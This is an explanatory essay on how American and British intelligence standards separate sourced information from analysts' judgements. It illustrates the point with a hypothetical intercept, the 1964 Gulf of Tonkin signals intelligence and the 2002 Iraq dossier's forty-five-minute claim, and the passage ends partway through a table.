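# Separating sourced fact from inference in intelligence assessments written under policy deadlines

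## How intelligence assessments separate evidence from judgement

An intelligence assessment is a document in which government analysts draw conclusions for a decision-maker from everything their agencies have collected on a question. It combines collected material, such as an agent's story, a photograph or a recorded telephone call, with the analysts' interpretation of that material, the suppositions they used to fill gaps and their estimates of what would happen next. A minister reading the assessment needs to be able to tell the two apart because they can be wrong for different reasons. Checking a source again may expose a lie or a repeated rumour, but it will not reveal that an analyst reasoned badly from a truthful report.

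The United States and Britain both have written rules for separating evidence from judgement. The American rules grew out of a law Congress passed in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after the agencies had wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The law contained four standards for analytic work (National Intelligence University, 2024), and a directive, ICD 203, later raised the number to eight and then nine. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets standards for analysts across government. PHIA (2019) had already included a set of standards and a scale of probability words in a framework for training analysts. The current text dates from March 2025.

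### From a telephone call to a key judgement

The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), better known as the Butler Report, gives a clear public account in its first chapter of how a British intelligence report becomes an assessment. The Committee of Privy Counsellors, chaired by Lord Butler, was examining British intelligence on Iraq and began by explaining the ordinary process of collection, validation, analysis and assessment.

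To illustrate the stages, suppose that GCHQ, the British agency that collects signals intelligence, records a call between two army officers in Sylvania, an imaginary state on bad terms with its neighbour Freedonia. One tells the other in English, "The special goods leave the depot tonight. The brigade must be ready by Friday."

Most readers in London will see only a linguist's translation of that call, and inference starts with the translation. If the Sylvanian word for "special" also means "stored separately", and one preposition means both "by Friday" and "on Friday", the linguist has to choose between meanings. She may be working from a poor line, with earlier calls to guide her. Unless she notes the alternatives so that the next reader can reconsider her choice, readers will take it as what the officer said. Butler's committee made a similar point about human sources, whose words usually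 reach an agency through a case officer who interprets them, "often literally". A source who heard the story from a friend adds another link to the chain. Mistakes are always possible when somebody in that chain doesn't understand the subject, such as the design of a nuclear weapon.

The next step is validation, which means checking the channel before anyone weighs the content. The committee thought this was rarely difficult for signals and photographs, apart from the risk that the target is staging a deception, but vital for human sources. Validating a human source involves checking whether everyone along the chain has quoted the informant properly, whether he could know what he claims to know and understands it, whether he is after money or trying to please, and whether the other side controls him. Validation of the Sylvanian call may be short, and a good result would establish that two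 officers really had this conversation, but not whether the speaker was right about the goods.

Analysts then put the content into context. A specialist in the Defence Intelligence Staff, the Ministry of Defence's analysts, remembers that international inspectors recorded chemical shells at this depot two years ago, which gives "special goods" a possible meaning. This inference is reasonable, but it is the largest in the chain, since nobody on the telephone mentioned chemicals. Butler's committee insisted that only experts in the subject can do this work, and added that an organisation may not notice which expertise it lacks. During the Second World War, Britain's main rocket expert declared that the object visible on German test stands could not be a rocket. He knew about solid-fuel rockets, which were impracticable at that size. The object was the V-2, which had a liquid-fuelled engine,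 and Britain had no experts on those engines.

Assessment brings in every other source, but reports that fit together do not necessarily confirm one another. In the committee's example, an agent reports that a factory has started up and imagery shows trucks moving around it, but both may rest on the same view of the outside of the building. The committee also warned of uneven standards of proof, where analysts readily accept a report that suits the existing picture and demand stronger evidence for one that doesn't. It did not accept, though, that a single source is always suspect. One photograph of missiles on launchers, with a division in the field, outweighs any number of agent reports that such divisions have no missiles.

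In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), made up of the heads of the intelligence agencies and officials from the main policy departments, handles the last stage of an assessment. At the time of the Butler Report, about thirty Cabinet Office officials wrote the drafts, groups of specialists usually debated them, and the JIC then issued one agreed text. JIC papers do not include dissents, though American estimates can. When JIC members remain unsure, they may set out alternative readings only if they all agree that each one is viable. The front page presents a few conclusions from the body of the paper as key judgements.

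Butler's committee heard that some readers saw important distinctions between "intelligence indicates" and "intelligence shows", or between "we judge" and "we believe". It also heard that there was no established glossary and that drafters were using their natural English. These readers were therefore inferring a line between evidence and judgement from wording that nobody had chosen to mark one. A telephone call about special goods could reach the front page as "Sylvania is moving chemical weapons" after each person along the way had added only a little interpretation.

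### What secrecy does to checking

People who work at the later stages often cannot catch mistakes made at the earlier ones, because they do not know who the source is. The Committee of Privy Counsellors observed that generally only the agency that collected a report can validate the chain behind it.

Agencies describe their sources vaguely to protect them. If four people attended a meeting, a report that quotes the meeting and describes its source exactly may get one of them killed, so the agency might write only "a source with direct access". A chemist in the defence ministry could see that an account of a production process makes no sense, but can't tell from that description whether it came from an engineer or the engineer's driver. The case officer knows it came from the driver, but may not know enough chemistry to notice the problem.

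It also becomes hard to check whether sources are independent. The committee warned that several sources may have a common origin, and when descriptions are blurred, two apparent sources may be the same person. Compartmented information, which only a named list of readers may see, makes this worse because the list may exclude the one specialist who would have objected. The committee's safeguard was a separate auditing element inside the collecting agency, which reviews cases without regard to how valuable the intelligence appears. This is sensible, though the auditors and case officers still work for the same agency.

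Ministers who receive intelligence see its secrecy more easily than its gaps. The committee thought that the procedures for protecting intelligence can reinforce a "mystique of omniscience" around material that may be "incomplete in undetectable ways". It recommended giving decision-makers experience in handling intelligence and a proper understanding of its limits, but admitted that this is not easy to do while keeping sources and methods safe.

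### Grading a source, and citing it

One old method is to attach a grade to the report, so that readers who may not know the source can see what its handlers think of it. Military staffs across NATO use a two-part code, often called the Admiralty code, in which a letter grades the source and a number grades the specific piece of information.

| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
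| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter and number in a grade are independent. A usually truthful agent with a wild story rates B5, and an anonymous letter that other evidence supports rates F1. Every grade is a judgement, though readers expect a plain fact about the report. Experimenters have tested whether two officers would pick the same grade. Intercepts are especially awkward to grade. The Sylvanian call rates F because the source that matters is an officer whose record is unknown, but an analyst is tempted to write A because nobody doubts that GCHQ recorded the call. A number of 1 requires other sources that are truly separate,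 which is hard to establish when sources are kept secret.

Besides grading, American analysts must cite their sources much as historians do. The requirement comes from *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The list in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* dates it to 22 January 2015. Analysts add a numbered endnote wherever they cite a source directly, or wherever a judgement, an alternative view or a confidence level depends on one. The note should lead to the most original usable report rather than somebody else's summary.

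Each citation comes with a source descriptor, a brief written account of what affects the source's quality, including its access, motives and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance of deception. Analysts have to take the descriptor from the source document and give a reason if they change it substantially. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the sources' overall strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the key judgements, and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. Checking for corroboration and contradiction would reveal the problem in the example of the lorries outside the Sylvanian depot, provided the writer knew enough about the sources. A supplementary standard from December 2024 covers the citation of open-source and commercial data, including, as Federal News Network reported, services that run on artificial intelligence.

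Analysts include less sourcing in assessments meant for a wider readership. They modify the sourcing in copies at a lower classification, or remove it if they must, and they remove all of it from anything meant for publication, which leaves the public with no means of testing the judgements.

### Words for probability

Readers can misunderstand a conclusion even when it is well sourced. In 1951 an American National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative kind of joint paper, described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office that produced it, recalled in his 1964 essay "Words of Estimative Probability" that a State Department official had asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then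 asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. In the essay, he proposed tying such phrases to ranges of odds.

The United States and Britain now both use seven-band scales to express probability. The American scale, in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), has two permitted sets of terms. The British scale, called the probability yardstick, is in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). PHIA had recorded no change to it by June 2026.

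| American terms (either set) | American range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
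| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The American bands touch, so every figure from 1 to 99 per cent has a term, and a figure on the boundary between two bands has two. PHIA's bands have gaps between them, so no British term covers 7, 37 or 50 per cent. The scales also differ enough to confuse allies who read each other's papers. An event at 42 per cent is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. American analysts who mix the two sets of terms have to add a disclaimer that the terms mean the same thing. PHIA prefers words to bare numbers because a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise for judgements that mostly don't rest on quantitative data. It also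 objects to sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but give no probability.

All of these words express likelihood, whereas confidence describes how strong the analyst's grounds are for the estimate. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Someone might also give each of two unknown boxers a 50 per cent chance of winning, but with low confidence, because one glance at the fighters could change the estimate. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from. Under ICD 203, confidence may rest on the logic and the evidence, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding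 of the topic.

ICD 203 also bars analysts from stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule. The rule makes sense because a hurried reader might remember only "high" or only "unlikely". A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, released by ODNI (2024), traces the ban to frustration among senior readers. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, issued guidance on separating the two statements in 2013, and the 2015 version of ICD 203 adopted it.

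The university's researchers doubted that this had solved much, and found a long history of confusion about confidence. Kent's essay did not discuss it. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried rating judgements with a percentage and source material with a letter, then dropped the idea. The first ICD 203 required confidence levels in 2007 but did not define them, and the agencies disagreed about the criteria. Some considered assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the scope for deception, while others looked mainly at the sources.

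The confusion reflects a conceptual difficulty, because doubts about the evidence also limit how extreme a probability an analyst can justify. The researchers illustrated this with two forecasts. In the first, Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow and the analysts have moderate confidence, which is plausible. In the second, it will "almost certainly" invade and they have low confidence, which the researchers called nonsensical, since weak evidence cannot justify a probability of 95 per cent. Yet the second forecast complies with the ban on combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence, because it puts them in separate sentences. The rule governs only where the words go, so an analyst can follow it and still be overconfident.

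### Information, assumption and judgement

The third of ICD 203's nine tradecraft standards deals most directly with separating evidence from inference. Under this standard, analysts should clearly distinguish the underlying intelligence information from their own assumptions and judgements. ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgements as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions". Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it or when it bridges an important gap in the information. They should then explain how the judgement would be affected if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name developments that would change the judgement.

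The other eight standards require writers to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, examine alternative explanations, make the paper relevant to its readers, argue clearly, note any change from earlier judgements, be accurate, and use graphics where these help. The accuracy standard includes a warning against dodging difficult judgements to avoid being wrong.

Under the *Common Analytical Standards*, which PHIA (2025) published on 24 March 2025, British analysts should distinguish judgements that rely on available information from judgements that rely exclusively on assumptions. This resembles the American distinction, but both categories are judgements. It shows readers which conclusions have some evidence behind them and which have none, whereas the American distinction shows where the sourced information ends and the analyst's judgement begins.

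Under the American rule, a writer may correctly label a conclusion as a judgement but leave the reader to work out how much evidence supports it. The British rule requires a flag only when a judgement rests exclusively on assumptions, so a writer may base one on a thin report and three assumptions without flagging it or showing where the report's content ends. Most judgements worth arguing about mix evidence and assumptions in this way, so the American rule seems more useful to a reader who wants to check the reasoning.

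British wording is also gentler elsewhere. American analysts "should" state the assumption an argument depends on, while British analysts "may". American analysts should also explain the consequences if the assumption fails, whereas British analysts should understand them. However, PHIA asks for a fully referenced version of every paper, with notes on the main evidence for each judgement and on contradictory evidence that affects it. It also asks for a description, where appropriate, of how strong the overall intelligence base is. Analysts keep the referenced version for audit, and the decision-maker may never see it.

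ICD 203 has had two technical amendments since James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the current version on 2 January 2015. The first strengthened the position of the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. It is dated 21 January 2022, which cannot be right because it refers to a memorandum signed on 22 August of that year. The second requires annual training in the standards. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* says the Director approved the standards in January 2015 and again in June 2023. June 2023 is therefore the best estimate for the date of the training amendment, inferred from the sequence of events. Neither amendment, by its own description, changed the definitions or the probability bands. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203 and ICD 206 in July 2026.

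### The call, summarised badly and well

Back at the Sylvanian depot, an officer has said that the special goods leave tonight and that the brigade must be ready by Friday. A duty analyst in a hurry might write:

> Sylvania is moving chemical weapons to the border and will attack Freedonia on Friday.

Nobody on the telephone mentioned chemicals, a border, Freedonia or an attack. The analyst has turned a deadline for being ready into a date for war, and one officer's instruction into a state's intention. The sentence could be true, but a reader cannot tell how much of it the analyst added, and will naturally suppose that GCHQ overheard all of it.

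An analyst who followed the American rules would need more room:

> In a telephone call on 3 May, one Sylvanian army officer told another that "special goods" would leave a depot that night and that a brigade must be ready by Friday. This comes from a single intercept, and we do not know how much either man knew of the brigade's orders. The word translated as "special" can also mean "stored separately", and "by Friday" could mean "on Friday". Neither man named the goods or the brigade's task. We judge that the goods are likely chemical shells. This assumes that the depot still holds the shells that inspectors recorded there two years ago. If Sylvania has since moved them, this judgement no longer holds. We also judge that an attack on Freedonia this week is unlikely. The brigade has held an exercise in each of the past three Mays, and another exercise would explain the deadline. We have low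 confidence in both judgements, because we have little reporting and have not been able to test the assumption. Decontamination vehicles in the convoy would strengthen the first judgement. A sudden recall of officers from leave would lead us to revise the second. This is our first assessment of activity at the depot.

The opening paragraph contains only what the call and its translation can support. The judgements start at "we judge", the assumption has its own sentence, and the confidence level is stated separately from "likely" and "unlikely". A real paper would also have an endnote with the report's identifier, date and classification.

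A British analyst could delete the two sentences about the depot's old stock and still follow PHIA's rule on assumptions. The judgement about chemical shells draws on a call and an inspection record, so it doesn't rest exclusively on assumption, even though the link between the two records is an assumption and the judgement would fail without it.

### Deadlines inside the rules

The better version is more than ten times as long as the bad one, and somebody may want it within the hour. Both governments count lateness as a fault in its own right, however good the assessment is. Timeliness is one of the five analytic standards in ICD 203, alongside objectivity and independence from politics, and means delivery in time for the reader to act. "Timely" is also one of PHIA's eight standards, with the same standing as "Rigorous". PHIA's 2019 framework required analysts to warn customers of a likely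 delay early enough to negotiate over it.

ICD 203 also allows for haste. Its standards cover every analytic product, but analysts apply them in a way that suits the product's purpose, sources, customers and "production timeline". An urgent missile warning, for example, should not need twenty endnotes. But ODNI sets no minimum, and the directive does not single out the distinction between information and judgement as the part to keep when time runs short. An editor shortening the Sylvanian paper would probably start by cutting the sentences on the translation, the depot's old stock and the annual exercise, but those sentences keep the reader from mistaking the analyst's inference for the officer's words.

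When a crisis makes full citation infeasible, ODNI requires the agency to reissue the paper with its sources as soon as it can, and within 30 days. ICD 203 has no similar requirement for a paper that presented a judgement as fact. A reissued paper may also arrive too late for a reader who has to decide what to do about a brigade that will be ready by Friday.

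## The Gulf of Tonkin intercepts, August 1964

On the afternoon of 4 August 1964, American operators in South Vietnam intercepted an order for some North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations" that night, but the order named no target. Before midnight in Washington, American aircraft took off to bomb North Vietnam in retaliation for a reported attack on two destroyers that had not happened.

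In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Hanyok used original reports from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency where he worked as a historian, to work out what had happened. According to Moise's *Vietnam War Bibliography*, the study first appeared as a top-secret article in an NSA journal dated Winter 2000/Spring 2001. The agency made it public in 2005.

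### A real attack and a reported one

The destroyer Maddox was patrolling the North Vietnamese coast, partly to provoke reactions that the radio operators on board could record. South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the same coast in a covert programme that the Americans planned and supplied. The two operations had separate commanders, and officials in Washington did not expect the North Vietnamese to connect them.

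On 2 August the interception system worked well. Shortly before noon a Marine unit at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, picked up a patrol boat's message about orders, an "enemy" and torpedoes, and sent out a warning. Three torpedo boats closed on the Maddox that afternoon. The Maddox fired three warning shots at about 3.05 pm, though the Johnson administration later insisted that the Vietnamese had fired first. Jets from the carrier Ticonderoga helped drive the boats off, and a single bullet hit the Maddox. Operators had also intercepted an order from Haiphong not to fight by day, so it looked as though the North Vietnamese navy had lost control of its boats. President Johnson responded with a protest note rather than air strikes.

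The next day a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, joined the patrol. According to *Encounters in the Tonkin Gulf* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Johnson had ordered both ships to destroy any vessel that attacked them. The commandos raided again that night. Meanwhile, analysts at Phu Bai misread a search for the damaged torpedo boats as a dangerous concentration of enemy craft.

Washington was on summer time, eleven hours behind the Gulf, so the night battle of 4 August fell in the middle of the President's working day. (Hanyok converts some of his times to Eastern Standard, which puts them an hour earlier.)

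| Gulf time | Washington time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4.27 pm, 4 August | 5.27 am | Phu Bai intercepts the order to get ready |
| 6.15 pm | 7.15 am | Phu Bai warns of a possible operation against the destroyers |
| 9.40 pm | 10.40 am | The Maddox reports opening fire; Phu Bai reports that one of the suspect boats is under tow |
| 10.50 and 10.54 pm | 11.50 and 11.54 am | A Navy station in the Philippines intercepts two messages about aircraft |
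| 11.35 pm | 12.35 pm | The supposed battle ends |
| About 1 am, 5 August | About 2 pm | Johnson approves a strike as doubts reach Washington |
| 2.33 am | 3.33 pm | NSA issues a translation that reads like a battle report |
| About 4.30 am | About 5.30 pm | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara lets the strike proceed |
| 10.30 am | 11.30 pm | Aircraft leave the Ticonderoga |

Both ships had reported a faulty radar two days before. Contacts now appeared on their screens for a few sweeps and vanished, and the Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds at them. Sonar operators kept reporting torpedoes, but they were hearing the destroyers' own propellers echoing off the rudders as the ships swerved to avoid the reported torpedoes. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats.

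Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, soon radioed that the "entire action leaves many doubts", except for an apparent ambush at the start. He proposed an air search for wreckage in the morning. At about 2 pm, when reports of those doubts were already arriving, Johnson approved a strike for early the next morning, Gulf time. Hanyok could not establish why Johnson moved so fast. Johnson was running for election against Barry Goldwater, a known hawk, and his officials had already drafted a resolution authorising him to use force in South-East Asia. Congress passed it three days later, empowering him to take "all necessary steps", according to AP's *US govt skewed intelligence to enter Vietnam War* (2005). But on the afternoon of 4 August, McNamara still wanted confirmation of the attack before the aircraft left.

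### Three intercepts

The Marines at Phu Bai had heard only the first part of the order for two patrol boats and a torpedo boat, T-333, to get ready. They translated the Vietnamese phrase *hanh quan* as "military operations", but it can also mean a long march or movement, which for a boat could be a voyage. At 6.15 pm they sent a "Critic", the most urgent kind of warning, about a "possible" operation against the destroyers. Herrick did not know that the Marines had inferred the target. By 7.40 pm he had dropped the word "possible" and was telling his superiors that he had information indicating an imminent attack by torpedo boats.

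The Navy station at San Miguel, in the Philippines, translated the same message and thought it was about refuelling T-333, which the fight of 2 August had damaged. San Miguel gave its report a lower priority, so it came out two hours after the shooting stopped. By then Phu Bai had cast doubt on its own warning by reporting, as the destroyers opened fire, that T-333 was under tow and apparently would not take part in any operation. The three boats spent the night on salvage work. NSA conceded in its first summary that they were probably not involved, but suggested that other boats had come from a base further south. Hanyok calculated that those boats would have had to travel 58 per cent faster than their top speed.

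San Miguel also collected the raw material for the intercept that mattered most to Washington. In its translation of one message, the North Vietnamese had shot at two aircraft, damaged at least one and "sacrificed two comrades". In another message, sent four minutes later, observers had seen an enemy aircraft fall into the sea and thought that an enemy vessel might be damaged. NSA combined the two messages into a single translation, in which the North Vietnamese had shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". It read like a commander's account of a battle with losses on both sides.

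Hanyok found that the later message carried its own North Vietnamese file number, so it was never part of the earlier one. He thinks the message about comrades probably referred to the fighting on 2 August. The other probably came from people near the coast who saw American flares and mistook them for falling aircraft.

The timing also makes it less likely that the message about comrades was a battle report. The North Vietnamese had logged it for transmission at 10.42 pm, about an hour after the destroyers opened fire and nearly an hour before the supposed battle ended. Somebody had to write it and encrypt it by hand before then. Hanyok believes that it came from headquarters in Haiphong. If so, somebody at sea had to send the news there first, probably in an account written at or before the first shots. NSA did not point out any of this in its translation, which it issued about three hours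 after the firing, just when officials would have expected a battle report.

The change from "comrades" to "ships" is harder to explain. The Vietnamese words are *dong chi* and *tau*, and Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, saw no reasonable way to get from one to the other. The original Vietnamese text is missing from NSA's files, as is a San Miguel translation that might settle the matter. One NSA linguist recalled that the analysts had wondered which battle the message described. They decided by what Hanyok called a "coin toss", taking the message to be about the reported attack because San Miguel had intercepted it during that attack.

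NSA used another altered message in a summary on 6 August, too late to affect the strike. At 2.11 am on 5 August, Haiphong had told a patrol boat that T-333 must mobilise when it met the enemy. The summary changed this instruction about a future encounter into a report that "Khoai had met the enemy", which NSA presented as further confirmation of the attack. Khoai was probably the torpedo squadron's commander. The summary cited no source for the line, and for years researchers could not find the original message.

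### Why the intercepts passed for fact

Officials in Washington could not see these choices in the text they received. They appeared to have the enemy's own words, spoken by people who did not know Americans were listening. The intercept seemed to need no interpretation, unlike the contradictory accounts of the sailors, pilots and radar operators. A letter grade for the source would not have exposed the problem, since nobody doubted that the North Vietnamese had sent the messages. American officials again used intercepts to make their case at the United Nations in 2003.

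San Miguel sent the Vietnamese text in technical supplements, which only a small circle of signals intelligence units received. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that his experts said "two comrades" could mean either two boats or two men. The obvious way to settle the question was to check the Vietnamese text, but in his account nobody did.

At around 4 pm McNamara and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, were still discussing whether there had been an attack. San Miguel's "comrades" version had contributed to the doubt. About ninety minutes later Sharp had NSA's version, in which two ships were lost, and told the Pentagon that it "pins it down better than anything so far". McNamara let the strike go ahead, and Johnson announced it on television late that evening.

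McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had listed five reasons for believing in the attack. Two were sailors' reports of a searchlight and of lights on a boat's bridge. Two more, the shots at American aircraft and the loss of two boats, came from NSA's translation. The fifth was Sharp's conclusion that an attack had occurred. If the translation persuaded Sharp, three of the five reasons had the same origin. Forty years later, Butler's committee warned about this kind of false corroboration.

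### What the summaries left out

Hanyok found 122 relevant signals intelligence products covering the Tonkin incidents, while the official version had used 15. He identified 59, issued between 3 and 6 August, that concerned the supposed second attack. NSA's October 1964 chronology used six of these, the only ones that could be made to show aggressive intent. The omitted reports covered the salvage work and a message telling a North Vietnamese tug to avoid the destroyers, among other things.

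These figures describe NSA's later write-ups, not what Johnson saw on 4 August, and some of the fifty-nine products postdate the strikes. Hanyok also claimed that administration officials received only the reports that supported the claim that an attack had occurred. This seems too strong, because by Hanyok's own later account, San Miguel's "comrades" report was adding to doubts that afternoon.

Some of the best evidence against an attack on 4 August was the lack of intercepted messages about one, which is hard to convey in a summary. On 2 August, operators had heard tracking reports, orders from shore and messages between boats. On the night of 4 August, they heard no such traffic connected with an attack and detected no North Vietnamese radar. Two days later, NSA asked the intercept team on the Maddox for proof of an attack, and the team had none. NSA also translated a North Vietnamese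 account of the recent fighting that covered 2 August and the American strikes of 5 August but did not mention 4 August.

The introduction to NSA's *Chronology of Events* said that a copy of the original North Vietnamese message would follow each signals intelligence report. Hanyok noticed that the supposed battle report, the most important item in the collection, appeared only in translation. Colonel Steakley's staff at the Pentagon were no more careful in their own record that August, *Chronology of Events on Desota Patrol and Incidents Involving the Maddox*. Its covering memorandum called North Vietnam's hostile intent "unmistakable", then added that intercepts were apparently still being sifted.

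### Honest mistake or deliberate skewing

Hanyok did not think anyone had manufactured intercepts, and he found no evidence that the White House had ordered NSA to produce a particular answer. He thought the staff handling the material believed the attack had happened, wanted to support the Navy's account and explained away whatever didn't fit. He described the story about boats from the southern base as an attempt to "cover the problem" that Phu Bai's second report had created, which would mean that people were protecting an earlier error. He called the selection deliberate, but he inferred this from the pattern of omissions and found no memorandum setting out a plan.

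NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), written by Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy and records, defended the staff. Giles accepted that there had been no attack, though he said the lack of intercepts about one could not prove it, and he was convinced by Hanyok's argument about the merged messages. But he thought the Marines had made a prudent assumption two days after a real attack, when most commanders would rather have a false alarm than no warning. NSA had few trained Vietnamese linguists and was in no position to contradict sailors who said they were under fire. Giles also said that NSA had distributed all its intercept reporting widely, and that the doubt about "comrades" had reached Johnson.

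Giles is right that silence alone proves little, though Hanyok also had evidence that the suspect boats were under tow. Giles's defence is much stronger for 4 August than for the days afterwards. He wrote that NSA consistently treated the intercepts as inconclusive from 5 August, yet its summary of 6 August claimed that they showed "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had engaged in preplanned combat. He also dismissed the October chronology as an internal history. Hanyok answered by citing a memorandum of 31 August 1964 that proposed a joint post-mortem with the Defense Intelligence Agency.

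Giles and Hanyok also disagreed about how much the intercepts had mattered. Giles quoted McNamara telling a Senate committee in 1968 that they were "not the deciding factor". Hanyok checked the transcript and found that a friendly senator, Stuart Symington, had supplied those words and McNamara had agreed. McNamara did say that he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts. The telephone calls from the afternoon itself are better evidence, and they show that the strike was on hold, pending confirmation, until the translation arrived.

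### What the deadline explains

Haste explains much of that translation. NSA's crisis team probably had fewer than ten people, working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours. Some of its linguists were only a year or two out of language school, and team members also had to brief the Pentagon. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, remembered that everybody wanted the intercepts quickly and "didn't want anybody to take any time to analyze it". He also recalled an instruction to give the facts with "no elaboration on the nature of the evidence", which would have kept the caveats out even if there had been more time.

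Time pressure also does not explain why NSA let the original warning stand. Phu Bai had undercut the warning nearly five hours before NSA issued the battle report, and San Miguel had issued its refuelling version almost an hour before the report. NSA compiled its October chronology two months after the strikes.

The early approval of the strike left no time for the daylight search that Herrick wanted. On 18 September two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the Gulf and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. Johnson already had his resolution by then, so he was under less pressure to act. The Joint Chiefs prepared another strike but also ordered a search for the next morning. The search found no wreckage or oil slick, and Johnson did not retaliate.

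## The British dossier on Iraq's weapons, September 2002

On 24 September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and Parliament met the same day to debate it. The Tonkin translations had persuaded a small group of officials, whereas the dossier presented the conclusions of a secret body, the Joint Intelligence Committee, to a public that could not check the underlying intelligence. The committee had never produced a public document. After the invasion the following March, searchers found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

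### From Sedgefield to publication

According to the Hutton Inquiry, the dossier began as a paper on the weapons programmes of four countries, which the Cabinet Office commissioned in February 2002 and the JIC's Assessments Staff wrote. Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, read a draft in March and was not satisfied. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* (2016), from Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, quotes his comment that the paper "has to show why there is an exceptional threat from Iraq". Two weeks later Straw received advice that the evidence would not convince the public of an imminent threat. The government narrowed the paper to Iraq, then shelved it in July.

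On 3 September, at a press conference in Sedgefield, his constituency, Blair announced that the dossier would appear within weeks. He had asked the Foreign Office for a briefing, which began its answer on whether Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction with "Yes". The Iraq Inquiry found that the Foreign Office had conflated past, present and possible future capabilities, and had not mentioned that the JIC's judgements were inferential. Blair told reporters that "we don't really know what is happening now", but also that there were vast stocks of weapons "unaccounted for". This meant only that UN inspectors, who left Iraq in 1998, had been unable to establish what had happened to the weapons.

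The recall of Parliament set the deadline, which fell three weeks after the announcement. Straw's special adviser, Michael Williams, read the existing draft and thought it was "certainly not a 'killer' dossier". He called publication of the strongest material "a political imperative". John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, and Sir David Omand, the government's security and intelligence co-ordinator, wanted the JIC to own the text so that it would stay faithful to the intelligence. Scarlett and the Assessments Staff took charge of the weapons chapters, using material from the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS), and the Foreign Office updated the chapters on human rights and inspections.

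Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, chaired a meeting about the dossier on 5 September. Four days later he told Scarlett that it "must be, and be seen to be, the work of you and your team". Further drafts followed on 10, 16 and 19 September. In *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (2003), the Foreign Affairs Committee objected to a special adviser chairing a meeting on intelligence, but found no improper influence by Campbell on the drafting.

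### Forty-five minutes

In late August, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), which runs Britain's human sources abroad, issued a report on Iraqi biological and chemical ("BCW") munitions. It said Iraqi forces could move them into place for an attack in 20 minutes on average and 45 at most. Sir Richard Dearlove, the chief of SIS, told the Hutton Inquiry that an established source had passed this on from a senior Iraqi officer. The report did not make clear which munitions it meant or where they would be moved from and to, and the Committee of Privy Counsellors called it "vague and ambiguous".

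If the officer meant battlefield shells, the timing was unremarkable, and a well-organised army might hope to be quicker. The report would then have mattered mainly because it implied that Iraq had such shells stored near its troops and a chain of command ready to use them. If he meant ballistic missiles, the report would have been startling. The Assessments Staff did not know which he meant, but judged that he was talking about battlefield munitions moving from forward stores to army units. They left this judgement out of both the JIC assessment of 9 September and the dossier.

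| Version | Wording | How the writers presented it |
|---|---|---|
| SIS report, late August | 20 minutes on average and 45 at most to move munitions into place | One informant's account |
| JIC assessment, 9 September | Munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20–45 minutes" | "Intelligence also indicates" |
| Draft main text, 16 September | The Iraqi military "may be able to deploy" the weapons within 45 minutes | A possibility |
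| Published main text | The Iraqi military "are able to deploy" them within 45 minutes of an order | "Intelligence indicates" |
| Published opening of the same chapter | They "are able to deploy these weapons within 45 minutes of a decision" | A plain statement |
| Published executive summary | Some weapons "are deployable within 45 minutes of an order to use them" | "We judge" |
| Blair's foreword | "military planning allows for some of the WMD to be ready within 45 minutes" | Something the dossier "discloses" |

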